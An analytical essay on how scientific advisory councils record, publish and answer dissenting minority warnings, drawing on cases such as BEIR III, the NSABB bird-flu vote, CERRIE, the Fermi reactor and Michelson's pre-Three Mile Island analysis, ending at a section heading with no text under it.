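In *Discerning Experts* (2019), Michael Oppenheimer, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues examined how large groups of scientists reach a common position. They interviewed participants and studied the history of assessments of acid rain, ozone depletion and sea-level rise. In a Common Dreams article (2019), they reported no sign of fraud or deliberate manipulation, but found that scientists tend to underestimate how severe threats are and how quickly they may develop. New or better data on ice extent, sea level and ocean temperature have generally shown worse conditions than earlier findings did, according to eceee's *The real reason some scientists downplay the risks of climate change*.

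They think one cause is "univocality", their word for the pressure scientists feel to speak with one voice. Policymakers add to this pressure when they ask for a single definitive answer. Project Syndicate's *Risky Advice* argues that experts typically respond by understating their uncertainty. The choice of participants may also have narrowed the range of opinion. *COVID-19 and the Paradox of Scientific Advice*, citing the book, notes that scientists who had publicly expressed political views were not invited to take part in assessments, even if they were the most competent in their field.

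The book's evidence doesn't show how much of the underestimation came from consensus drafting. Oppenheimer and his colleagues saw no reason to doubt that the assessments accurately reflected what the expert communities thought. If so, some of the error existed in the field before drafting began. Sea level also rises a little every year, so scientists can check forecasts against measurements, which they can seldom do for a rare disaster.

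### Britain's emergency science group

When a council barely discusses an option, it can be hard to tell whether dissent was suppressed or nobody raised the question. Britain's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), for example, barely considered a lockdown in early 2020. But according to *COVID-19 and the Paradox of Scientific Advice*, minutes from its behavioural subgroup show that advisers were unsure how the public would react to various measures, and were divided over whether people would accept efforts to isolate the most vulnerable.

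The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, which has legal powers to demand evidence, published its first report, on the country's pandemic preparations, in July 2024. It concluded that advisers did not have enough freedom to express dissenting views, and that groupthink, the tendency of a close-knit group to settle on a view without testing it properly, had often undermined their advice. The inquiry recommended bringing in "red teams" of outsiders to challenge the plans.

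Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, had given the inquiry a different explanation in 2023. He said it would have been very surprising for a scientific committee to propose, between emergencies, something as drastic as a lockdown unless a senior politician had asked it to. On this account, the advisers were keeping to their job rather than holding back out of fear of dissenting.

Whitty's defence is reasonable for the years before the pandemic, when no minister had asked about lockdowns. It is less convincing for early 2020, because members said afterwards that they had partly ruled the idea out on political grounds. But the inquiry's finding about groupthink concerned preparations, so it doesn't show that SAGE suppressed a dissenting view in March 2020. Outsiders can challenge a group that has stopped questioning itself, but if the problem is a narrow question, a minister has to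 ask a broader one or allow the advisers to.

### A middle estimate of radiation risk

In 1976 the EPA asked the National Academy of Sciences, a private body that advises the government, for an updated estimate of the harm from low doses of radiation. The Academy's radiation committee produced a report known as BEIR III, after the committee's initials.

The committee had plenty of data on high doses but little on low ones, so its members had to estimate low-dose risk by extending a curve from the high-dose data, and they disagreed about the curve's shape. The risk of cancer is proportional to the dose in the linear model and to the square of the dose in the quadratic model. The squared term rests on the theory that radiation must damage a cell in two nearby places to cause a lasting change. The linear-quadratic model adds the two terms together.

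Suppose all three models give the same risk at 100 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation), and the two parts of the combined model contribute equally at that dose. At 10 rads, the linear model gives 10% of that risk, the quadratic model 1%, and the combined model 5.5%. At 1 rad, the linear estimate is a hundred times the quadratic one. BEIR III, formally titled *The Effects on Populations of Exposure to Low Levels of Ionizing Radiation* (National Academy of Sciences, 1980), acknowledges that its low-dose estimates depended more on the assumed curve than on the data.

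The committee's chairman, the epidemiologist Edward Radford, favoured the linear model, and the subcommittee on cancer voted in October 1977 to use it for every cancer except leukaemia. The Academy released the report at a press conference in May 1979. Knudson (1980), a reporter for the Baltimore Sun, writes that a committee member, Harald Rossi, then presented a much lower estimate from the quadratic model and said support for it was growing, and that Radford challenged him to a public debate. According to Knudson, the Academy's president, Philip Handler, was "aghast" as he listened from the back of the room.

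Handler stopped distributing the report and appointed a smaller group from the committee to rewrite the cancer section, deliberately leaving out Radford and Rossi. According to Albert Hilberg, the committee's staff scientist, the group at first could not find a compromise between the linear and quadratic models. Then Jacob Fabrikant, who led the discussions, asked whether there was one, and the group settled on a model that combined the two, which roughly halved the 1979 estimates.

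The final version, in July 1980, estimated that a single dose of 10 rads would increase cancer deaths by between 0.5% and 1.4% of the natural rate. It used the linear model as an upper limit for most cancers and the quadratic model as a lower limit. The Academy printed dissents by Radford and Rossi unedited. In his covering letter, Handler advised the EPA to use the linear estimates if society wanted to be cautious, and the middle ones if it wanted the scientists' best judgement.

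EPA officials could see three estimates, the reasoning behind them and the names of the two members who refused to endorse the result, which gave them more information than a bare consensus would have. William Mills, who ran the EPA office that set radiation standards, expected to use the linear model for some types of radiation and the combined model for others.

The committee based its middle estimate on a combined model that it thought was consistent with evidence from human populations and laboratory biology, but Hilberg's account suggests that the group also chose the model because its members could agree on it. He told Knudson that the rewrite had "simply confused the issue". Handler said that splitting a disagreement down the middle would be "a lie" and that it was better to state the range of uncertainty. The published report split the disagreement and also stated the range.

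Radford also objected that the report put his preferred estimate, from the linear model, at the top of its range. He argued that this model could slightly underestimate the risk if some people were unusually susceptible to radiation. But his case was not decisive either, because he conceded that several curves fitted the Japanese bomb survivors' data about equally well and that the choice between them remained arbitrary.

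Radford's view was the subcommittee's official position in 1977 but had become a dissent by 1980. He complained that the subcommittee had never rescinded its vote. Handler replied, in effect, that the vote no longer reflected members' views, since by August 1979 Rossi's side had become the majority "if you count noses". Radford partly blamed the schedule. The Academy's staff had wanted the report finished in 1978, so the subcommittee took the linear model from the previous report without examining the scientific case for it in detail. Members ended up arguing about it at a press conference because they had not argued the question through in private.

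### The biosecurity board's vote on bird flu

In 2011 the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a standing council run by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), reviewed two unpublished papers on H5N1 bird flu. Ron Fouchier's laboratory in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had each altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for humans. The board feared that someone could use the papers to make a dangerous virus and recommended publishing them without the details needed to repeat the work.

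Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured full publication, and both scientists revised their papers. Anthony Fauci, whose institute had funded both studies, called on the board to reconsider, according to MDedge's *Controversy Over H5N1 Flu Continues*. The board met on 29 and 30 March and voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 to support publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

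NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) sets out the reasoning on both sides. The majority thought that Fouchier's paper would not immediately help anyone misuse the research, because the mutated viruses did not appear to be both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air. The six members in the minority thought they did. They also doubted that the promised benefits would come soon, since existing surveillance was poorly equipped to spot such a virus before it spread. Readers can see which factual question divided the board, but the report gives no probabilities, so they can't tell whether the minority thought a disaster was twice or a thousand times as likely as the majority did.

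One of the six dissenters, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, complained to the NIH on 12 April that officials had "designed" the agenda and list of speakers to produce the outcome. *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) describes his leaked letter. The article appeared in CIDRAP News, which is published by the research centre Osterholm directs. He wrote that the experts who discussed how easily others could repeat the work did similar research themselves, and that the board heard from nobody directly involved in bird flu surveillance. He called the classified security briefing "useless". He said he did not suspect a sinister motive, only a wish to get the government out of a difficult situation. Another dissenter, the retired judge Susan Ehrlich, said Osterholm's points deserved serious discussion.

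Amy Patterson, the NIH official Osterholm had written to, rejected the charge point by point (CIDRAP News, *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB*, 2012). She said the NIH had sent members a draft agenda on 21 March and had no record of any comment from Osterholm. She also said that officials from the US agriculture department and the World Health Organization had represented surveillance work, and that many members had told her the security briefing was thorough. Osterholm himself, she added, had presented some of the views he said were missing.

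Osterholm said that he had recommended independent experts whom the NIH did not invite, but Patterson said that the NIH had received no suggestions from him. Neither letter shows that different speakers would have changed anyone's vote. All six dissenters accepted one paper and rejected the other after the same presentations, which is some evidence that members were weighing the science.

A stronger criticism is that members' options were limited. Maher writes in *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications* that officials had essentially ruled out sharing the full details only with vetted experts because they thought it would be too difficult. Members who still preferred the board's original compromise had to choose between full publication and none. The 12 votes therefore don't show how many members would have supported full publication if a restricted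 version had been available.

The board did not meet for nearly two years after November 2012, though its charter called for two meetings a year, according to Pandora Report's *Is the NSABB Still Relevant to Today's Biosecurity Challenges?* (2014). In July 2014 the NIH told 11 of its 23 voting members that it was replacing them. CIDRAP News' *Wholesale roster change coming for US biosecurity board* quotes the agency as calling this routine rotation. The 11 were the last of the original members from 2005, and the NIH had extended their terms several times.

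David Relman, one of the 11, had "some suspicion" that members' opinions had played a part in the dismissals, but no objective evidence. Paul Keim, a former chair who was also leaving, firmly rejected the idea. Richard Ebright, a biologist who was not on the board, told Lincoln Daily News that the intention was clearly to eliminate review of research that makes dangerous pathogens more dangerous. The NIH replaced all the longest-serving members, which supports its explanation. But the agency never explained the long gap between meetings, during which no member could record a dissent. Relman found the gap far more upsetting than the dismissals.

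The board still formally exists, but its official NIH page, *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)*, lists five voting members out of a possible 25 and no meeting since November 2024. Three of those five members would make a quorum. The charter on the page dates from April 2024 and was to lapse after two years unless the government renewed it. The board's latest assignment is to recommend ways to stop people from using AI models and biological data to design dangerous pathogens.

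## Publishing minority opinions and answering them

The US biosecurity board printed both sides' reasons after its split vote on bird flu, and the National Academy of Sciences printed two dissents with its 1980 radiation report. Other councils leave dissents out of their reports. A member who loses an argument is in a much stronger position if a rule entitles her to publish her reasons, and stronger still if the ministry must then answer them, but few councils have both rules.

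### What the rules guarantee

EU food law gives dissenters the strongest right to publication. Under the current text of its founding regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the European Food Safety Authority must publish all its scientific opinions without delay, always including any minority opinions. It must also publish participant lists and minutes, including those of the working groups that support its panels. The older wording, kept in the British copy of *Regulation (EC) No 178/2002* (2020), already required the publication of minority opinions but covered only the minutes of the panels and the main scientific committee.

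The regulation has a procedure for conflicts between EFSA and another EU body, but none for conflicts inside a panel. The article on publication doesn't define a minority opinion or require the panel to reply to one, so a panel could publish a dissent in full without answering it. In comments EFSA collected on its draft transparency guidance, Germany's nature conservation agency complained that the draft did not explain how to document the handling of minority opinions.

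The statute of Germany's Council of Economic Experts is unusually clear about minority opinions, though the council does not deal with dangerous technology. Under its *Act on the Appointment of a Council of Experts on Economic Development* (1963), three of the council's five members must approve any resolution, and a minority that differs on specific questions "has the right to express its disagreement in the Report". The government must send parliament its comments on the annual report within eight weeks and state what conclusions it draws for economic policy. The public can read that a member dissented and why, but members and staff must keep the council's deliberations secret.

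A right to dissent does not guarantee that dissents will carry new information. Potrafke's *Minority positions in the German Council of Economic Experts* examines the council's votes from 1971 to 2011 and finds that members nominated by the trade unions were about 70 percentage points more likely than others to vote against the majority. A reader could therefore have predicted many of the dissents just by knowing who nominated each member. Still, a seat that reliably produces a dissent ensures that the government sees the opposing argument.

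The *Code of Practice for Scientific Advisory Committees and Councils* advises British committees to aim for consensus, but not at the cost of hiding different views. If members can't agree, the record should include the majority and minority positions, the reasons for the difference and the remaining uncertainties. The committee need not name anyone unless the people concerned ask it to, so a dissenter can choose between protecting her reputation and using it to support the warning. A member who thinks the committee's methods are not rigorous enough can raise this with the chair, then with the ministry's chief scientific adviser, and can ask for any remaining concerns to be recorded.

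The same code says that once the committee has settled its position, including any minority position, members should support it and not undermine the committee's authority. They may speak to the media in a personal capacity, but must not comment on the committee's work or its confidential discussions. However, an annex to the code includes the principle that scientific advisers are free to communicate their advice publicly, subject to normal confidentiality. The two passages can be reconciled if "their advice" means the committee's agreed advice, but neither would give much help to a member whose dissent the committee has left out.

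In the United States, members of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a standing council on nuclear safety, can attach signed "additional comments" to the committee's letters. This is the committee's own practice, as the statute that created the committee does not mention dissents. The comments can be as short as a paragraph, but readers see them alongside the advice they dispute.

| Body | Must the report include a dissent? | Can the public follow the debate? | Must the government answer? |
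|---|---|---|---|
| European Food Safety Authority | Yes, by law | Published minutes | No rule on answering minority opinions |
| German Council of Economic Experts | Yes, by law, if the minority wishes | No, deliberations are secret | Yes, within eight weeks, but not point by point |
| UK scientific committees | Yes, under guidance | Published minutes, usually without names | Should explain decisions publicly, especially if they depart from the advice |
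| US reactor safety committee | No, but members may add comments | Mostly open meetings | Usually replies, by custom |

None of these rules specifies how prominent a dissent must be. A minority opinion printed on page 200 can satisfy a publication rule, and a disagreement can be reduced to a footnote, as happened in the EU's AI ethics guidelines. The rules also do not require the ministry to answer the minority as well as the council. The German government has to comment on a report that may contain a dissent, but it can limit its comments to the majority's chapters.

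### The Fermi reactor

The reactor safety committee owes its legal status to a report that the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) tried to keep private. In January 1956 a group of companies led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor, later named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, on the shore of Lake Erie about 30 miles from Detroit. The AEC, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, asked the committee for its opinion.

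The committee replied on 6 June that it knew of no calculation showing the reactor would be unsafe at the site, but that it did not have enough information to give an assurance that it would be safe there. A small experimental breeder in Idaho had partly melted the previous November, and the committee wanted more experiments before anyone relied on the design.

The AEC did not publish the report, but one of its commissioners, Thomas Murray, mentioned it to a congressional committee that summer. Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, asked to see it. The AEC would give it to him only if he kept it confidential, and he refused. In August the AEC granted a construction permit.

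The AEC could defend going ahead because the permit was conditional, and the companies would have to show that the reactor was safe before they could run it. The Supreme Court accepted this two-step procedure in 1961, after trade unions challenged the permit. But the procedure did not require secrecy. People in Detroit could have judged for themselves whether construction should start while the safety question was open, and it would be harder to refuse the companies a licence once they had spent the money.

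The committee expressed these doubts as a body, so they were a minority view only in the wider sense that the officials in charge did not share them. If a ministry could withhold the whole committee's advice, a single member's dissent had even less protection.

In 1957 Congress made the committee a statutory body through the Price-Anderson Act, which mainly dealt with insurance for nuclear accidents. After that, the AEC could no longer abolish it. The Act also required the committee to review applications for power reactors and made its reports on them public, except for classified material.

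In October 1966, a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant in the reactor and some of the fuel melted. No dangerous amount of radiation escaped. The accident shows that a partial meltdown was possible, but it does not prove that the advisers were right to hesitate in 1956, because they had asked for evidence and had not predicted a particular failure. The company also did much more testing before it received an operating licence.

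A rule that every report must be public does not help readers if the council agrees not to write one. Publication did not end the pressure on the committee, but seems to have moved some of it to this earlier stage. In 1966 the committee drafted a letter urging better protection in case a reactor core melted through its containment. The AEC's leaders did not want the letter to appear and offered to set up a task force. The committee accepted the offer and did not send the letter, according to a later account by one of its members, David Okrent.

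The committee's reports became public before its meetings did. After the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 took effect, a lawyer working for the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader threatened to sue over the reactor committee's closed sessions. The threat got parts of the meetings opened, according to *Toward an Open Advisory System*, a chapter of *Advice and Dissent* (1974) by the physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel. They thought the law was useful but weak, because officials who closed a meeting without good reason faced no penalty and a court ruling might come too late to matter.

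In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order to reform the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over the AEC's regulatory work. The order required the NRC to cut the committee's staff and functions to the legal minimum and to focus its licensing reviews on truly novel or noteworthy issues. This was meant to speed up licensing, and there is a case for sparing a part-time committee from reviewing familiar designs. But whoever decides that an issue is not novel also decides that the committee will not report on it, and without a report a dissenter has nowhere to attach the comments that the 1957 law would still protect.

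### CERRIE

Britain set up a committee to include dissenters, and it still ended without an agreed minority opinion. In 2001 the environment minister, Michael Meacher, created the Committee Examining Radiation Risks of Internal Emitters (CERRIE) to study radioactive material that people breathe in or swallow. Official risk estimates relied heavily on data from survivors of the atomic bombs in Japan, who had received most of their dose from outside the body in a single burst. Critics thought that particles lodged in the body could do far more harm than those estimates implied.

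Meacher chose 12 members from the nuclear industry, environmental groups, the national radiation protection board and universities. Two of them, Chris Busby of the environmental consultancy Green Audit and Richard Bramhall of the Low Level Radiation Campaign, were prominent critics. In his foreword to the *CERRIE Minority Report 2004* (Bramhall, Busby and Dorfman, 2004), Meacher wrote that he had asked members to agree where they could, explain in plain language where they disagreed, and propose research that might settle the matter.

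The committee met 16 times between December 2001 and June 2004 and held a three-day workshop, at a cost of about £445,000, according to Hansard (2004), the official record of Parliament. Most members concluded that the standard approach was broadly sound but that its estimates were very uncertain, in some cases by a factor of ten in either direction. Gould and Leake (2004) reported in the Sunday Times article *Government gags experts over nuclear plant risks* that Busby and Bramhall thought the standard approach understated the risk by a factor of up to 300. The Low Level Radiation Campaign's own summary, *Minority Report of CERRIE*, put the factor at between 100 and 1,000.

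The rest of the committee was also divided. Almost half the members thought that new findings about how cells respond to radiation had immediate implications for safety standards, according to Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine. For example, radiation that hits one cell may also affect neighbouring cells that it did not hit. Other members thought the evidence was too incoherent to act on. So there were at least three positions on the committee, and the argument over the most extreme one got most of the attention.

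Busby and Bramhall asked to include a dissenting statement in the final report, and the committee agreed. They then spent about three months negotiating the wording. The environment ministry's lawyers wrote to all 12 members, warning that they could be sued for defamation if they included the text. One meeting became a shouting match that some members feared would turn into a fist fight. The committee eventually left the statement out, and Busby and Bramhall withdrew their support for the report.

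Nuclear Engineering International quotes three reasons from the committee's report: the drafts did not properly identify why the two disagreed, members felt bound as scientists not to help publish factual errors, and some did not want to expose their employers to legal liability.

The dissenters published their minority report on 7 September 2004, six weeks before the official one. *Cover-up claim over report on nuclear power dangers* (Woolf, 2004) reports that Meacher, whom the prime minister had sacked the previous year, accused the government of trying to suppress politically and economically undesirable information. Two members of the secretariat partly sided with the dissenters. Paul Dorfman, the committee's secretary, co-wrote the minority report. Marion Hill, a radiation scientist who was not an anti-nuclear campaigner, had resigned in February, accusing the chairman and a colleague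 of biasing the drafting against the two dissenters. She told the Sunday Times that it was "a complete failure" for a scientific committee to be unable to write about its disagreements.

Some defenders of the official report came from outside the nuclear industry. Pete Roche, a committee member and Greenpeace consultant, said that Meacher had listened to only two members and that the report represented all views fairly. The chairman, Dudley Goodhead, said that the committee had examined the two members' theories and found that the evidence did not support them and in many cases contradicted them. The environment minister, Elliot Morley, told Parliament in July 2004 that it was regrettable that members had criticised the report before it came out (Hansard, 2004).

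CERRIE's parent council, the Committee on Medical Aspects of Radiation in the Environment (COMARE), published its own response on the same day as the official report. COMARE's *Ninth Report* (2004) blames the dissenters for writing a long separate document instead of adding their reasons point by point, as the rules required. It also admits that the official report "does not always clearly set out the reasons for lack of consensus", which is similar to Meacher's complaint.

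The official report included some of the two men's views, but only in the majority's words. For instance, it records that two members believed artificial radioactive substances were more dangerous as a class than natural ones, because living things had evolved alongside the natural ones, and that most of the committee disagreed.

The parent council also investigated the claim, asking for two checks on how large the error could be. In one, Gerry Kendall of the radiation protection board started from an existing estimate that natural alpha particles and similar densely ionising radiation caused about 16% of fatal childhood leukaemia and related cancers. If the true risk were more than about six times the estimate (100 divided by 16), this radiation would cause more of these deaths than actually occur. An error of 300 times would imply 48 times as many of these deaths as occur from all causes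 combined.

Kendall's limit comes from natural radiation, so it would not have persuaded someone who thought that artificial substances behave differently. The other check addressed artificial substances directly by comparing people who had absorbed large amounts of radioactive material, at the Mayak and Sellafield nuclear sites and along Russia's Techa River, with the Japanese bomb survivors. The best estimates of their leukaemia risk for a given dose ranged from 0.3 to 4.8 times that of the survivors, and the highest upper limit was 14.3 times. For solid cancers, the highest upper limit was 3.5 times. The doses were uncertain, and the Sellafield figures did not separate internal from external radiation, but the Mayak and Techa results still made a factor of several hundred implausible.

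The dissenters were therefore probably wrong about the size of the risk, but that did not justify leaving out their statement. Publishing it beside these calculations would have let readers compare the two and weakened the charge of a cover-up. Members were right to refuse to sign statements they believed false, but a dissent does not need the majority's signatures. The committee could have printed the statement under the two dissenters' names, removed any passage that defamed a particular person, and added a reply.

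It isn't clear who is to blame for the lawyers' letters. The committee made the decision itself, and members said they had asked for legal advice because the text was inaccurate. But the advice came from the ministry that had paid half of the committee's costs, and 12 individuals were told they might be sued personally. Under the current British code, ministries should arrange indemnity for members from appointment. The code discusses liability for negligent advice but doesn't specifically address dissents that might be defamatory. A council that guarantees minority opinions should decide in advance who checks them for legal problems, who pays if somebody sues, and how long the negotiation may last.

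A member whose dissent the council rejects has to decide whether to publish it herself. *The Advisor's Dilemma*, another chapter of Primack and von Hippel's book, says that advisers usually keep quiet because they would lose their access by going public, and a more compliant person might replace them. The chapter argues that advisers overestimate what they will achieve later by staying inside, because they can see that the current battle is difficult and imagine that future ones will be easier. Primack and von Hippel knew of many advisers who had failed to warn the public, but of none who had sought publicity for an unfounded concern. CERRIE is a possible exception. Going public there also put the majority at a disadvantage, because newspapers reported the claim of a 300-fold error weeks before anyone could read the majority's reasons for rejecting it.

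### Does openness encourage dissent?

A council can publish a member's final dissent or the whole debate. Publishing the final dissent rewards her for holding her position, since outsiders will see her reasons. Publishing the whole debate may instead discourage dissent, because it also exposes her half-formed doubts, naive questions and any objections she later drops.

The best evidence comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. It decides policy rather than advising on it, but it is a small group of experts who argue about uncertain evidence, and it changed its rules abruptly. For years its staff taped meetings to help write the minutes, and most members believed the tapes were then erased. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, members learned that the staff had kept transcripts going back to 1976. The Federal Reserve agreed to publish them after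 five years.

The public already knew how each member had voted, and the official record gave dissenters' reasons, so only the debate became newly public in 1993. Economists could also read what members had said in earlier meetings, when the members thought nobody outside would ever know.

Ellen Meade and David Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, used transcripts from 1989 to 1997 to record whether each member voiced disagreement with the interest rate that the chairman, Alan Greenspan, proposed. Members became less willing to do so once they knew that their words would be published. In an earlier article, Meade found that over the same years members disagreed with Greenspan in discussion about 30% of the time, but fewer than 8% of votes were formal dissents. Votes alone would therefore have missed roughly three in four disagreements.

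A simple comparison of before and after could mislead, because Greenspan's reputation grew during the 1990s and the economy became steadier, so members might have objected less anyway. In *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat (2018) tried to address this by comparing how the behaviour of newer and more experienced members changed after 1993. They analysed the transcripts of all 149 meetings that Greenspan chaired, using software that sorted the words of each speech into topics. A steadier economy should affect both groups, but newcomers have more to gain or lose from what outsiders think of them, so publication should affect them more.

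Newer members did change more, in two ways. When the committee discussed the state of the economy, they covered more topics and used more figures, which suggests that they prepared better. When it turned to setting interest rates, they took less part in the debate, which suggests that they were conforming. To judge which effect mattered more, the three economists measured how much colleagues later talked about the topics each member had raised. By this measure, newcomers became more influential after 1993, so the benefit of better preparation seems to have outweighed the harm from conformity.

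The two studies are compatible, because members can arrive with better evidence and still be less willing to challenge the chairman. For a minority warning, it matters which change is larger. A member can influence the topics of conversation without being willing to say that everyone else is badly wrong. A member who suspects a rare disaster often begins with an awkward question rather than a prepared case, and if publication discourages the question, better-prepared speeches may not make up for it. The committee also differs from councils on technology risk because its members set interest rates eight times a year and soon see the results, while experts on reactors or pathogens may wait decades to find out who was right.

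These findings suggest keeping some of the discussion private, or at least unattributed, until members have reached their positions. They give no reason to hide final dissents, which were public throughout. The German economists deliberate in secret but have the right to dissent publicly, and their minority votes have continued for decades. This doesn't prove that the design works, since the trade unions' nominee might dissent under almost any rules.

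Secrecy also does harm, as the long-withheld minutes of Japan's disaster planners showed. *Toward an Open Advisory System* accepts that officials and advisers need some private conversation, but points out that most of an advisory committee's work concerns facts and analysis, not political choices. It cites an appeals court ruling, in a case about a secret report on a supersonic airliner, that officials could protect factual information only if they could not separate it from policy-making. A council could similarly publish its evidence, calculations and any dissents promptly, and withhold only the record of who said what.

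Publishing the evidence also lets outsiders help a minority that is too small to check everything itself. After outside scientists criticised a leaked advisory report and the US Environmental Protection Agency rejected the report's recommendation, William Ruckelshaus, the agency's first head, said he could no longer just call a group of scientists to his office and announce a decision based on their advice. He said he now had to make the evidence available for other scientists and the public to examine.

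### Information that would help an attacker

Some warnings are dangerous to publish in full. A member who thinks terrorists could disable a reactor's cooling, or that a laboratory method could make a virus spread more easily, may have to describe exactly how to convince her colleagues. The council can keep that description out of its public report by putting it in a confidential annex. The British code allows committees to put sensitive information in a "non-disclosed annex" to their minutes, and lets them withhold advice to protect national security or to avoid helping someone commit a crime. A committee that withholds its final advice should record why and publish the advice as soon as the reason no longer applies.

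The danger is that officials will put the warning itself in the annex along with the details. In the late 1960s a panel of the US President's science advisers examined the safety of underground nuclear tests. It wrote that the public should not have to accept risks from purely internal government decisions if officials could release the information without endangering national security. The panel recommended publishing its report, but the government kept it secret. Secrecy can also spread out of habit. In 1970 a Defense Department task force estimated that the government could classify perhaps as much as 90% less scientific and technical information.

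Under EU food law, a company may ask the food safety authority to keep its manufacturing process confidential if disclosure would significantly harm its interests. But the authority must still publish any information that forms part of its conclusions and concerns foreseeable effects on health. The rule was written for trade secrets, but a council could divide its reports the same way to protect security. The public report would state how likely and how severe each side thinks the disaster would be, how many members hold each view and what they want the government to do. A confidential annex would hold the method, the location of the weak point or the genetic sequence.

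With the bird flu papers of 2012, for example, the board could have published each side's estimate of the chance that someone would misuse the research without mentioning any mutations. In other cases even the conclusion would help an attacker, for instance by identifying a power station that is unusually easy to sabotage. The council could then disclose only that it has sent a confidential warning and that some members dissented, and give the annex to a security-cleared parliamentary committee.

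A confidential annex also means that fewer people can check a dissent. Members without clearance may have to vote on a danger without being allowed to see the details. The British code gives them limited help by saying that if the secretariat withholds information from the committee, it should tell the chair and explain why. Primack and von Hippel wanted Congress to create an independent board that could hear challenges to classification and overrule officials. Such a board would help a minority most, since the majority and the ministry may both be content to keep the annex confidential.

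### Michelson's analysis and the duty to respond

A written warning can reach the right people and still have no effect if nobody has to answer it. Carlyle Michelson was an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned power company, and a part-time consultant to the reactor safety committee. In 1977 he studied what would happen if a reactor made by Babcock & Wilcox developed a very small leak. Most safety analysts at the time concentrated on large pipe breaks because they assumed that a system able to cope with those could also cope with small ones.

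Michelson worried about the pressuriser, a tank that keeps the cooling system's pressure steady. Operators used the water level in this tank to judge how much water was in the whole system. He worked out that during a small leak, steam could form elsewhere and hold water up in the tank. The gauge would then show plenty of water while the reactor core was running dry. Operators who trusted the gauge might switch off the emergency pumps that were keeping the core covered.

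Michelson gave a handwritten draft to Jesse Ebersole, a member of the reactor safety committee. Ebersole put related questions to a company that wanted to build a plant of this type, and showed the draft to an NRC staff engineer. That led to an internal memorandum in January 1978 about misleading pressuriser readings, but the NRC did not pass the warning on to reactor operators. The Tennessee Valley Authority sent a typed version to Babcock & Wilcox, the manufacturer, in April 1978. The company replied about nine months later but did not settle the matter.

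On 28 March 1979 a valve at the top of the pressuriser stuck open at Three Mile Island, a Babcock & Wilcox plant in Pennsylvania. The gauge showed a high water level, so the operators cut back the emergency pumps. The core was uncovered long enough for about half of it to melt.

Michelson had identified the mistake that turned a minor fault at Three Mile Island into a meltdown, and the remedy was simply to tell operators not to rely on that gauge alone. However, he had analysed a larger model of reactor and had not predicted this exact sequence of failures. Nor was his the only warning. In September 1977 a valve had stuck open at a similar plant in Ohio, and operators there had also cut back the pumps too early, which prompted engineers at Babcock & Wilcox to call for new instructions.

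Several people read Michelson's analysis and thought it raised a real question, and each passed it on or asked for more information. No one seems to have refuted it or deliberately suppressed it, but none of these readers had to decide by a certain date whether he was right. The analysis circulated as a consultant's draft, not as formal advice from the committee, so the NRC's leaders never had to accept or reject it.

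A duty to respond is meant to keep agencies from ignoring their advisers' warnings. In October 1979, the presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident recommended that the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards be able to raise any safety issue in licensing proceedings and require a formal response from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It also recommended that individual members be free to testify at hearings, which would have let a dissenting member argue directly to the people deciding on a licence.

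Existing duties to respond vary in strength. The German government must respond within eight weeks, and its comments go to parliament, where opponents can point out anything left unanswered. In the United States, the advisory committee law gives the President a year to tell Congress how he will act on a presidential committee's public recommendations, or why he will not. This rule does not cover most American committees, because they advise agencies. Under the British code, ministers should publicly explain why they depart from scientific advice, and should normally meet the committee's chair before rejecting it. They should also not criticise or reject advice before it is published. But the code is guidance, and if a minister ignores it, the committee can do little except complain to more senior officials and explain its advice in public.

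A ministry can satisfy any of these duties with a polite letter that has no substance. A reply is useful only if it addresses the step in the argument on which the warning depends. In Michelson's case, the NRC would have had to say whether the gauge could mislead operators in the way he described, what calculation or test supported its answer, and what operators should do in the meantime. A vague promise of further study would have left the last question obviously unanswered.

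Answering warnings takes time that engineers could spend on other hazards, and a determined dissenter could overwhelm a ministry with demands. Councils could limit the burden by requiring answers only to written warnings that identify a specific failure and give evidence for it, and by letting the ministry refer to an earlier answer if nothing has changed. A low threshold makes sense for the first reply because a $50,000 check on a warning about a $1 billion accident is worth making if it has more than a 1 in 20,000 chance of preventing the accident.

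The ministry's duty to consider the council's advice should also cover advice from a minority, or from a consultant whose analysis a member formally adopts. Otherwise a majority of the council must accept a warning before the ministry has to consider it. Michelson's warning had not reached a vote. After the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC created an office to learn from problems at operating reactors and appointed Michelson as its first director.

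## When minority warnings are wrong

Michelson's analysis is famous because the accident happened. Another engineer may have studied a different reactor fault just as carefully in 1977, but if that fault never occurred, no presidential commission would have looked for his draft. People forget the dissenters who were wrong, so a list of ignored warnings can't show how often minorities are right.

Such a list can mislead badly. Suppose councils receive 1,000 minority warnings, of which 20 are correct. Later writers remember 15 of the correct ones and five of the 980 mistaken ones. The dissenters in their books are right 75% of the time, but only 2% of all the warnings were correct. The same weakness affects Primack and von Hippel's remark that they knew of no adviser who had publicised an unfounded concern.

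Hindsight can also make a good warning look wrong. If a government bans a chemical that would have killed 500 people, nobody can identify the people it saved. And an expert who put the chance of a disaster at 5% was not wrong merely because the disaster didn't happen.

To count wrong warnings fairly, researchers would have to collect every warning that a group of councils received and follow each one for decades. The best available substitute is a study of alleged false alarms.

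### The 88 alleged false alarms

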